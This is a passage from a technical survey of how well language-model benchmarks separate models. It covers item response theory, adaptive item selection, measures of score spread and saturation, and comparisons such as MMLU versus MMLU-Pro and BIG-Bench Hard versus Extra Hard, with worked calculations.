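With ten items, adaptive testing halves the distance, and more than half of that improvement comes from the scoring alone. With 500 items, the choice of items makes almost no difference to the ranks, but it still reduces noise. The scores of successive versions fluctuated about half as much with 500 adaptive items as with 500 random ones, while changing only the scoring did not reduce the fluctuation at that length.

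During the last 30% of its training, OLMo2-7B showed no clear gain in accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items, but its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. The benchmark looked saturated when measured by accuracy on random items, even though some of its items could still be used to measure progress. However, most of the six models have around 7 billion parameters, and tracking one small model as it learns is easier than ranking rival frontier models.

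The advantage of adaptive testing can disappear quickly as the test gets longer. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used 192 models to fit item parameters to eight safety benchmarks, which test behavior such as refusing harmful requests, and checked the method on held-out models. On three of the benchmarks, ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items the advantage was 4–21%, and with 50, random items did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing is most attractive when each item is expensive to run.

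### Simpler methods, and the trouble with new models

Estimating a model's full score using fewer items may not require item response theory. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of estimating the full score from 50 items, on 19 benchmarks. The best method based on item response theory had 30% less error than the plain average of 50 random items. An ordinary regression that used the results on random items, and was trained on other models' full scores, had 37% less error than that average.

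Careful item selection can still help a regression. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) select items that predict the full score and don't duplicate one another. With training data from 30 models and 5% of the items, regression on the selected items predicted scores and rankings better than the methods based on item response theory, which need many models for a good fit. The regression performed poorly when it was trained on very few models.

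All these methods work best on models that resemble those already tested. When Zhang and colleagues used results from weaker models to predict the scores of the strongest, no existing method consistently beat simply averaging the scores on a random sample of items. A correction they introduced did, but only modestly. The methods' weakness on stronger models is a serious problem when comparing frontier models, since a new one is often better than every model tested before it.

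If none of the earlier models solved an item, their answers show that it is hard but not how hard. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives all such items effectively the same maximum difficulty. An exceptionally strong new model would soon reach these items, and the method would give no basis for choosing among them. They recommend refitting the parameters regularly with newer models. A new benchmark may have no earlier results to fit, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes in arguing for a method that needs none.

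Even well-known tests can have sparse results for individual questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of question-by-question results for the 2,500-question test of that name, covers 1,792 of the questions and 19 systems. It includes only 39% of the possible results, an average of about seven systems per question. Two systems scored exactly zero, more likely because of a fault or gap in the records than a complete lack of ability. Seven right-or-wrong answers are too few to estimate three parameters per question without strong assumptions.

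### Unstable parameters and more than one ability

Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, but with only a few dozen models, some items will separate the strong from the weak perfectly by chance. The best-fitting curve for such an item is a vertical step, so its estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by dividing their models into two halves and fitting each half separately. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. Adding a prior, which pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

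Choosing the items with the highest estimates also selects for large upward errors, the same problem that arises when a model tops a leaderboard partly by luck.

Some programs calculate an item's difficulty by dividing by its discrimination, so when discrimination is close to zero, the difficulty can take almost any value. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this in an analysis of MMLU, where college mathematics, abstract algebra and high-school mathematics had the lowest average discrimination. It also stresses that such figures depend on the models tested as well as the items. Mathematics items that fail to separate one group of models might separate another group well.

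The formula also assumes that a single ability explains all the answers, which is clearly false for safety tests. Models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on answering harmless requests that look harmful. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each of the eight benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variation in those abilities and three explained 77%.

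The assumption of a single ability seems less harmful for tests of knowledge and reasoning. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results from versions with several abilities, though about a hundred models may have been too few to fit them. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) keeps one overall ability but also places models and items on a shared map, where the distance between a model and an item affects the chance of a right answer. The map can account for two equally able models doing better on different items, a difference that would be put down to chance if each model had only an ability score.

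The assumption matters when researchers use item statistics to look for faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) flags items on which better models tend to do worse, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged items. But an item that tests a separate skill could produce the same pattern.

Choosing informative items also removes many faulty ones. On MMLU, the adaptive tests of Hofmann and colleagues contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled items per 100, compared with 0.75 for random selection. But an item with high discrimination can still be faulty. Suppose a wrong answer key leaks onto the internet, and the newest models have learned it but older ones have not. The newest models would be marked right for giving the wrong answer, and older models that answered correctly would be marked wrong. If the newest models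 were also the strongest on the rest of the test, the faulty item would appear to be one of the most discriminating.

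## Surveys of score tables: how spread is measured and which benchmarks have lost it

Item response studies need every model's result on every question. Score tables give only one figure per model, but researchers can collect them for dozens or even thousands of benchmarks. They can then calculate how far apart the models' scores are on each benchmark and look for what the benchmarks with tightly bunched scores have in common.

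In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language. They tracked the best score on each benchmark over time, not the gaps between models. Of the 1,079 curves they could classify, 460 looked most like steady growth, 378 like early levelling off, and 241 like a flat period followed by a jump. The late jumps suggest that a plateau may not be permanent.

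Later surveys measure the distances between models directly, but they don't agree on how to do it.

### Three measures of spread

*Signal and Noise* uses dispersion, which is the spread divided by the models' average score:

dispersion = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score.

Dividing by the mean puts benchmarks with different scoring scales on a common footing.

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, use a Discriminability Score:

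Discriminability Score = (*σ* / mean score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores. They regard values above 0.4 as good and values below 0.2 as minimal.

The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues considers only the top five models. It divides the gap between the first and the fifth by the standard error of that gap, and then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

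*R* = (first score − fifth score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−*R*²).

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the standard error. An index of at least 0.7 counts as "high" saturation and one of at least 0.9 as "very high". The standard error comes from the usual formula for two separate scores, except that it uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so a test of 400 questions counts as if it had only 20.

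The table applies all three measures to the four invented tests, assuming that each has 400 questions.

| Test | Scores of the five models | Dispersion | Discriminability Score | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 12, 21, 33, 44, 55 | 1.30 | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Trivia | 42, 53, 61, 72, 84 | 0.67 | 0.23 | below 0.001 |
| Mazes | 31, 29, 32, 30, 31 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Sums | 96, 97, 95, 97, 96 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.90 |

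For Mazes, the first and fifth scores are 32 and 29. With 20 effective questions, the standard error of the difference is 14.6 points, so *R* is 0.21 and the index is exp(−0.04), or 0.96.

All three measures put Repairs and Trivia well ahead of Mazes and Sums. But Repairs gets twice the dispersion and twice the Discriminability Score of Trivia, although the distances between the models are almost the same. This is because both measures divide by the mean, which favours hard tests, and the average score on Repairs is about half that on Trivia.

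It also makes the result depend on whether we count right answers or wrong ones. If we replace each score with the error rate, the dispersion rises from 0.67 to 1.12 on Trivia and from 0.02 to 0.53 on Sums.

The saturation index doesn't have this problem, because swapping right and wrong answers leaves it unchanged. But it has no term for the ceiling, so Mazes gets a slightly higher value than Sums.

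### Testing whether spread is useful

*Signal and Noise* checks its measure against a practical decision, the choice between sets of training data. Training a large model on each set is too expensive, so developers usually train small models and choose the data that produced the best one. This works only if the small models rank in the same order as large models trained on the same data would.

The researchers used models trained on 25 different datasets, at several sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the 300 possible pairs of datasets that the smaller models put in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models did. They call this share decision accuracy, and random guessing would give about 50%.

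They measured noise by how much a model's score moves between the last few saved versions of its training run. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scores spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 versions, and little of that variation reflected lasting improvement. They divided this noise by the mean score, as they did with dispersion.

Across benchmarks, the ratio of dispersion to noise correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, accounting for about 63% of the variation, while neither correlated with it alone. Both parts matter because models' scores can be close together but steady, as on HellaSwag, or far apart but noisy, as on ARC-Challenge. The ratio also largely removes the bias towards hard tests, because the mean appears in both parts and roughly cancels.

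The 0.79 may be slightly inflated, because the researchers tried about 20 other measures of spread and chose the one with the highest correlation, though they report that many of the others gave similar results. I take *Signal and Noise* as good evidence that spread means little until it is compared with noise.

The evidence comes from small models, though, and the noise it covers is variation during training, not variation from the choice of test questions. Nobody has shown that the same ratio predicts which benchmarks rank frontier models reliably.

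The study also found two ways to recover discriminative power from existing questions, one of which was to drop the noisiest parts of a test. On MMLU, 16 of the 57 subjects had a better ratio than the full set and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. The researchers suspected that faulty questions were partly to blame, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most known errors were also among the 20 with the worst ratios. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven.

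The other was to score models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, instead of marking their answers right or wrong. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, this raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0, and the decision accuracy of 150-million-parameter models rose from 46% to 77%. Small models fail nearly all the questions, but some come closer than others, and right-or-wrong marking doesn't record that difference. A benchmark on which every model scores near zero may therefore still contain a usable ranking, but it can't be recovered from a table of accuracies.

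### The Discriminability Score on real benchmarks

Qian and colleagues calculated their score for 15 benchmarks, using 11 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Five of the results show how the score behaves.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Lowest and highest score | Discriminability Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | 0 and 62 | 0.79 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 0 and 53 | 0.74 |
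| IFBench | Following instructions | 11 and 32 | 0.31 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 49 and 87 | 0.16 |
| ARC | School science | 56 and 95 | 0.11 |

The models are almost twice as far apart on ARC as on IFBench, yet IFBench's score is nearly three times as high. The same bias towards hard tests separated Repairs from Trivia. A developer who chose benchmarks by this score would tend to pick difficult ones, whether or not they ranked models better.

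The score also doesn't account for how many questions a test has. AIME 2024 has only 30, so each answer is worth 3.3 points and any two models that don't tie are more than 2 points apart. For two models scoring around 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 13 points. Among the mathematics tests, AIME's ranking of the models also agreed least with the others, which is what we would expect from a noisy test.

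To check whether their measures were useful, Qian and colleagues built shorter tests from about 35% of the questions, choosing those that separated the models and on which larger models outperformed smaller ones from the same family. The shorter tests ranked the models much as the full ones did, with an agreement of 0.93 on a scale where 1 means the same order. But a random 35% of the questions did nearly as well, at 0.91 ± 0.04.

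The selected questions gave more consistent rankings than the full benchmarks when the researchers resampled them, with agreement between samples of 0.69 compared with 0.59. Discriminability didn't produce that gain, since questions chosen for discriminability alone scored 0.50, worse than choosing at random. The shorter tests moved three models that had played no part in the selection by an average of one place out of 14, but these models differed greatly in size, so they were easy to rank.

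This is a much weaker test than the one in *Signal and Noise*, because it judges success by agreement with the original benchmark. If the original ranks models badly, a shorter version that reproduces those rankings will still count as a success.

The scores also don't directly measure how well the benchmarks separate frontier models, since none were included. MATH-500 gets 0.16 with these 11 models, but the five best scores that Akhtar and colleagues recorded on it all lie within one point of each other, so its Discriminability Score for those five models is zero.

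### Sixty benchmarks and their top five models

Akhtar and colleagues measured how much benchmarks have lost the ability to separate the top models. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring and reasonably current results, generally requiring each to appear in at least five reports. They then added some others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps, which brought the total to 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's top five scores and properties such as its age, size and answer format.

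Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. "Nearly half" fairly describes this sample but is not an estimate for benchmarks in general, because the researchers selected widely used tests and added others to suit their hypotheses.

The paper used five models because three gave unstable results and a longer list would have included older models. It works through five examples. The last two columns below apply the same formulas with every question counted.

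| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with every question counted | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 | 8.7 |

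The difference between the two index columns is so large that the square-root rule needs a closer look.

### MATH-500 worked through

The top score on MATH-500 was 99.2%, by OpenAI's o3, and the fifth was 98.2%, by Claude Opus 4. Under the square-root rule, 500 questions count as 22.4, so the standard error of the difference is

√( (0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4 ) = 0.034, or 3.4 points.

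The one-point gap is 0.30 standard errors, so the index is exp(−0.30²), or about 0.92. With all 500 questions, the standard error is 0.72 points, so the same gap is 1.40 standard errors and the index is exp(−1.40²), or about 0.14. The benchmark moves from the "very high" category to "low" without any change in the scores.

Despite this, the top models on MATH-500 are hard to tell apart. The gap of 1.40 standard errors is below the usual threshold of 1.96, and also below the 1.6 or so that chance alone would, on average, put between the first and last of five equally able models. Of the 500 questions, o3 missed about four and Claude Opus 4 about nine. Even if Claude missed the same four and five more, that result would be no more lopsided than five fair coin flips all landing the same way, which happens about 6% of the time.

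When every question counts, equally able models usually get a low index, so an index of 0.14 doesn't mean that MATH-500 separates its leaders. The category labels make sense only with the square-root rule.

LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, has a published index of 0.77 and is counted among the 29 highly saturated benchmarks, but by the usual standard it can probably still separate its best model from its fifth best. Their scores are 2.9 ordinary standard errors apart, and the highest and lowest scores of five equally able models would be more than 2.7 apart only about 5% of the time. The same may be true of some of the other 28, especially the larger ones. On a test of 10,000 questions, an index of 0.7 would correspond to a gap of about six ordinary standard errors.

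### The case for the square-root rule

Benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' sample range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, so they chose the square root as a compromise between counting every question and ignoring test size. If every question counted, they argue, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. Ignoring size would treat a lead on 30 questions like a lead on 30,000.

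They also checked how much the choice matters by recalculating the index for all 60 benchmarks.

| Change to the method | Correlation with the original ranking | Benchmarks that stay in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models in place of the top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Every test counted as the same size | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Every question counted | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks hardly changes, which supports using the index to find those with the most tightly bunched scores. The categories are much less stable, and only 11 of the 60 benchmarks keep their label when every question counts. The paper says that most changes are to a neighbouring category, but three of its five worked examples would move two or three categories.

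A better argument for discounting questions than the one in the paper is that related questions provide less information than unrelated ones. In Qiu's experiment, 100 problems built from ten templates provided only about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The square-root rule would count them as 10, which is close. But most benchmarks don't contain ten versions of each problem, and counting 500 varied mathematics problems as 22 is a far larger discount than the evidence justifies.

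Score tables don't allow a paired comparison, so the index treats the models' scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, which makes it err in the same direction.

The finding that many popular benchmarks barely separate their top models looks sound. The figure of 29 out of 60 is much less reliable, because it depends on a discount and a cut-off that the researchers chose by judgement.

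The number of tests counted as saturated depends on the cut-off. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which compares how well 41 models identify what a user's message is asking for, calls a test saturated when more than half of the models score above 80%. SNIPS meets that condition, with 32 models above 80%. They include BLOOM-7B, which scored 91.4% on SNIPS but did very badly on the other tests. LiveBench has the highest index of the five worked examples, but it would not count as saturated under this rule because its best models scored only about 79%.

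### Age, size and the usual safeguards

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for benchmark properties associated with saturation. Older benchmarks had a higher average index, but the trend was not statistically significant on its own. In a regression that considered many properties together, age and test size were the two most consistent predictors. The regression accounts for about 88% of the variation in the index across the 60 benchmarks it was fitted to, but a model with many terms can fit 60 cases closely without predicting new ones well.

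The finding that larger tests are less saturated follows partly from the formula. If the first and fifth models score 86.5% and 83.5%, the index is 0.97 with 100 questions and 0.70 with 10,000. Larger tests do measure small differences more precisely, so the finding is true in a sense, but it isn't independent evidence of how benchmarks age.

The most widely quoted result will probably be that keeping a test's questions private doesn't protect it from saturation. Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets under "Myth Busting" in their conference slides. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study found no sign that privacy helps, but it could easily have missed a large benefit.

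The result for answer format is better supported. The sample had 28 benchmarks with fixed options and 31 with open answers. The two groups were of similar age, and their indices didn't differ meaningfully, so there is little reason to expect that switching from multiple choice to written answers will alone keep a test useful for longer. Multilingual tests looked more resistant than English-only ones, mostly because they were newer.

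Expert curation is the only safeguard described in the paper's abstract as making a difference. This is plausible, since I expect careful experts to write harder questions.

 But the groups in that comparison differed in age, which makes the effect hard to isolate. The paper's two sample records are also both of expert-made tests, and neither escaped. MATH-500 has an index of 0.92. The recorded scores on GPQA Diamond, from 87.7% down to 82.9%, give about 0.80 by the same formula. (The record lists 564 questions for GPQA Diamond, which has 198. Correcting that would raise the index to 0.88.)

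Another common recommendation is to replace questions regularly, and Akhtar and colleagues suggest that this may help. They give Dynabench, a platform that keeps collecting new questions, as an example of a resistant design, but it is not among their 60 benchmarks. LiveBench is among them, and its index is 0.99 even though it refreshes its questions regularly to keep them out of training data. Fresh questions can stop models from memorising answers, but they won't separate models that perform equally well on them.

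### Why the models bunch together

A survey at one point in time can't establish why a benchmark lost its spread. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the effect of age mainly to exposure, meaning that developers repeatedly tune models against the same test and that its questions leak into training data. But ordinary progress would produce the same pattern, because a test written to be hard for 2019 models would be easy for later ones, and they would all score near the maximum even without exposure. Separating the two explanations would take something like a new set of equally hard questions, on which scores would fall only if exposure had inflated them.

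The level at which scores bunch is suggestive but not conclusive. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) grouped benchmarks by task type and compared their saturation indices with their best scores. The highly saturated mathematics tests all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing tests were also highly saturated, but their top scores were well below the maximum.

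Majumdar attributes the pattern to a limit that no model can exceed on some tasks. A writing prompt, unlike a mathematics problem, doesn't contain everything needed to determine the answer, because it doesn't specify what a particular reader will like. If so, the writing tests are closer to saturation than they look, because the highest achievable score is far below 100%. But the pattern would also fit two other explanations, since inconsistent graders or a weakness shared by current models would hold scores down too.

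A weakness that models share can disappear when someone finds a new approach. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which models were stuck until this happened. A survey just before then would have found scores tightly clustered at a low level, and no one could have predicted the improvement from those scores.

Score tables also go out of date. Akhtar and colleagues found that many weren't updated regularly and that different tables for the same benchmark sometimes used different test setups. Developers make this worse when they drop an old test from their reports. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* notes that recent frontier reports favour GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and newer versions of ARC-AGI over MMLU and MATH-500. The top five on an abandoned test may then stay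 the same for years, so their index will describe old models.

### Tied scores and unequal models

Models with the same score may still differ in ways that matter to users. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* argues this using CORE-Bench, which asks AI agents to reproduce the results of published research. Developers often replace a benchmark with a harder one once accuracy levels off. The paper argues that this neglects other useful measurements, including how reliably and efficiently an agent works, how well it handles unfamiliar tasks and how much it helps a person working with it. A table of accuracies would show two equally accurate agents as tied even if one cost a tenth as much as the other and was therefore clearly the better choice for many users.

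Equal accuracy can also hide a difference that a harder test would reveal, as with the two Qwen models on MaScQA. GLM-4.5 and Claude Opus 4, which both scored 98.2% on MATH-500, may be another such pair.

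## The same models on older and newer tests

Score tables for different benchmarks usually cover different models, so one benchmark may have a wider spread of scores than another only because its models are more varied. A cleaner design runs the same models on an old test and a new one, then compares the spread of scores on each. But a new test usually differs from the old one in several ways, and the scores alone don't show which change widened the spread.

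### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

MMLU, released in 2020, has about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in March 2023, and more than a year later most leading models were still at 86 or 87%. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, describe a successor with 12,032 questions, which they built in four steps:

- They ran eight small models on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly.
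- They added harder problems, mostly in science and engineering, from a website of worked solutions and two research datasets.
- They had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong options, which gave most questions ten options.
- They had experts check the answers, and then check the options that another model had flagged as possibly correct.

Five models were run on both tests, once allowed to reason step by step and once asked for the answer directly.

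| Model | MMLU, step by step | MMLU-Pro, step by step | MMLU, direct | MMLU-Pro, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 72.6 | 87.2 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5 | 63.7 | 86.7 | 48.4 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.4 | 55.7 | 78.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.7 | 35.4 | 66.6 | 31.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 62.4 | 33.7 | 66.0 | 27.0 |

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4-Turbo grows from 2.2 points on MMLU to 8.9 on the newer test. The paper's introduction gives 1 and 9 because it uses a lower MMLU score for GPT-4o. The lead roughly quadruples in points but less than triples in standard errors, from 5.6 to about 15 by the unpaired formula, because scores closer to 50% are noisier.

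So MMLU had enough questions to detect the 2.2-point lead, but its sensitivity to prompt wording was a bigger problem. When Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts, a model's score typically varied by 4 to 5 points on MMLU, about twice GPT-4o's lead. On MMLU-Pro it varied by about 2 points, far less than the 8.9-point lead. This is the best evidence in the paper that MMLU-Pro more reliably separates models of similar ability.

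MMLU-Pro doesn't widen the gap between every pair of models. When the models answered directly, GPT-4-Turbo beat Phi-3-medium by 8.7 points on MMLU but by only 0.9 on MMLU-Pro. Anyone who compared only those two models in that setup would have concluded that MMLU was better at separating models.

The subject scores help explain GPT-4o's larger lead on MMLU-Pro. In law and history, where every MMLU-Pro question comes from MMLU, GPT-4o trails GPT-4-Turbo by 0.2 points in law and leads by 2.4 in history. It leads by 13.3 points in mathematics and by 19.1 in engineering, where 93% of the questions are new. Dropping easy questions and adding answer options therefore did little to separate the two models in law and history. Most of the separation came from problems that require calculation or several steps of reasoning, which are less common in MMLU. Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o's score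 by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro but by only 1.5 on MMLU, which also suggests that the new test measures a different mix of abilities.

MMLU's creators estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, about one point above GPT-4o's score. That estimate was for different questions from those in MMLU-Pro, so the 17-point difference between it and GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro score is not a valid measure of the model's gap to human experts.

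By 2026, MMLU had largely disappeared from reports on frontier models, and researchers were already making harder versions of MMLU-Pro. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026), a study of how models' internal activity changes on unfamiliar or difficult inputs, adds further plausible wrong options to MMLU-Pro's ten answer choices and calls the result MMLU-Robust. The 8.9-point lead comes from comparing two 2024 models, so it does not show that MMLU-Pro can separate the leading models of late 2026.

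### How much of a wider spread is arithmetic

Adding options widens a spread even if the models' knowledge stays the same. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random from *m* options. Its expected score is

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *m*,

so the difference between two models is the difference in what they know, multiplied by 1 − 1/*m*. That factor is 0.75 for four options and 0.9 for ten.

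| Test-taker | Score with four options | Score with ten options |
|---|---|---|
| People who know 95% | 96.25 | 95.5 |
| Model that knows 80% | 85 | 82 |
| Model that knows 70% | 77.5 | 73 |
| Difference between the models | 7.5 | 9 |
| Human gap of the weaker model | 18.75 | 22.5 |

The score gap between the models grows by a fifth, and so does each model's gap to human scores. The new answer format alone could therefore account for a headline about a larger human gap.

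The wider spread has some value, because lucky guesses add noise and are rarer with ten options. Separating the two models by 1.96 standard errors takes about 206 questions with four options, or 163 with ten. But real models rarely guess completely at random, and adding six implausible options makes no difference to a model that has already narrowed the choice to two.

We can correct the scores on both tests for guessing by solving the formula for *k*, treating every MMLU-Pro question as having ten options. With step-by-step reasoning, the spread of the five models is 26.3 points on MMLU and 38.9 on MMLU-Pro, an increase of 48% that falls to 23% after the correction. The correction matters much less for GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, whose corrected difference still more than triples, from 2.9 points on MMLU to 9.9 on MMLU-Pro.

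Removing easy questions also widens the gap between models' scores. If GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo had both answered all 5,886 dropped questions correctly, removing them would have increased the 2.2-point lead to 3.8 points. Reducing lucky guesses could raise that to about 4.6. On these assumptions, the two effects account for about half of the 8.9-point lead, and the rest must come from new questions, more tempting wrong options or both.

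### When an added option is also correct

The guessing formula assumes that the added options are wrong, but *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) did not make sure of this. The study took 12,000 Turkish exam questions with five options each and gave each question five more options, copied from other questions on the same subject. A search program proposed candidates, and a language model had to pick exactly five, even if none of them suited the question.

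This procedure can add bad options. The program removed exact duplicates, but the only safeguard against options that meant the same thing or had little to do with the question was an instruction to the model. An option that was wrong for its original question can also be right for the new one. For example, if a question asks which animal is not a mammal and the official answer is "shark", the model might add "eagle" from another biology question, which would also be correct but would earn no mark.

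GPT-6 Astra answered 981 of the questions in both versions, and its score fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. Fewer lucky guesses would explain only about 0.8 points of that fall. In 102 of the 115 cases where its answer went from right to wrong, the model chose a borrowed option.

The score fell by 24.4 points on the 250 questions that a keyword search identified as negatively worded, such as "which of these is not…", compared with 5.9 points on the rest. We would expect this if many borrowed options were also correct, since most things fall outside any given category.

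Bayram also had two people review a sample of 200 questions, half of them negative. One found more than one defensible answer to 47 questions, while the other found more than one for 31 and left 25 unresolved. These counts are rough because the reviewers weren't subject experts, may have used AI tools, and saw each other's answers before the final corrections. The order of the options also changed between the two versions, which may explain some of the fall.

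The ten-option scores are therefore lower, but they aren't a better measure of GPT-6 Astra's knowledge. If people had taken only the five-option version, the 10.6-point fall would appear to widen the gap to human scores by the same amount. The effect on discriminative power is less certain, because only one model took both versions. A question with two right answers probably adds noise, since a model that identifies both has to pick one and may lose the mark by chance.

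MMLU-Pro had the same problem during its construction. Reviewers found 1,953 correct options marked as wrong in the questions kept from MMLU alone. They removed these options, which is one reason 17% of the final questions have fewer than ten. Bayram's results suggest that this review was at least as important as the extra options.

### BIG-Bench Hard and BIG-Bench Extra Hard

BIG-Bench Hard started with a large gap between model and human scores, but it didn't stay useful for long. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators picked 23 tasks from a larger collection because no language model had beaten the average human rater on any of them. They published it in 2022, and within about two and a half years the best models scored above 90%.

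In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) attribute this only partly to the models' progress. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers, so guessing alone earned a high score. Some questions had shortcuts. In a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever there were three line-drawing commands.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaced each task in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one in the same area. The researchers kept making the tasks harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70% on each. Making a task longer wasn't always enough. When they lengthened a set of true-or-false expressions, one model wrote a line of Python to evaluate them. The researchers then replaced some of the "True" entries with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which a program can't evaluate.

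This comparison is weaker than the one for MMLU because Kazemi and colleagues don't give scores for the same models on both tests. For the old test, they give only a general figure of over 90% for the latest models. Scores on the new test do spread out, but how much depends on how they are averaged. The official score is a harmonic mean, which heavily penalises a model for doing badly on any one task. The table compares it with the ordinary average of the 23 task scores.

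| Model | Ordinary average | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 54.3 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 35.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 6.0 |

DeepSeek R1 is well ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash by the ordinary average but behind it by the official score, mainly because it scored zero on two tasks. Only 20 more correct answers out of 4,520 would have raised it to 5% on each of those tasks and doubled its official score to 13.5. That makes the official score a poor basis for ranking models that are close together, although Kazemi and colleagues' aim of rewarding models that are competent across the board is reasonable.

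o3-mini leads by both methods, but not on every task. It beats GPT-4o by 90% to 6.5% at counting objects in a long list, and loses by 24% to 38.5% at recognising sarcasm. The new benchmark clearly separates o3-mini from the other models, and much of that separation comes from formal tasks such as counting, arithmetic and planning.

### Many tests on one scale

Comparing tests in pairs is impractical when there are dozens of them and most models have scores on only a few. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links tests through the models they have in common. If models A and B have scores on an old test, and B and C have scores on a new one, A and C can be compared through B's two scores.

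Ho and colleagues applied the curve from item response theory, without the guessing parameter, to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each model gets a capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination. They fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

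The research group Epoch AI uses an updated version of this method to calculate its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and the scale has no maximum. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope by comparing WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. The second row below extends the same curves to two much stronger models.

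| Capability of the two models | WeirdML scores | ARC-AGI scores |
|---|---|---|
| 140 and 150 | 39% and 59% | 25% and 72% |
| 165 and 175 | 83% and 91% | 98% and 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates the first pair by 47 points and WeirdML by only 20. For the second pair, which is near the 2026 frontier, WeirdML still shows a gap of about 9 points, while ARC-AGI has almost no room left to show one. A steep slope helps a benchmark separate models only when their ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, as is also true of single items.

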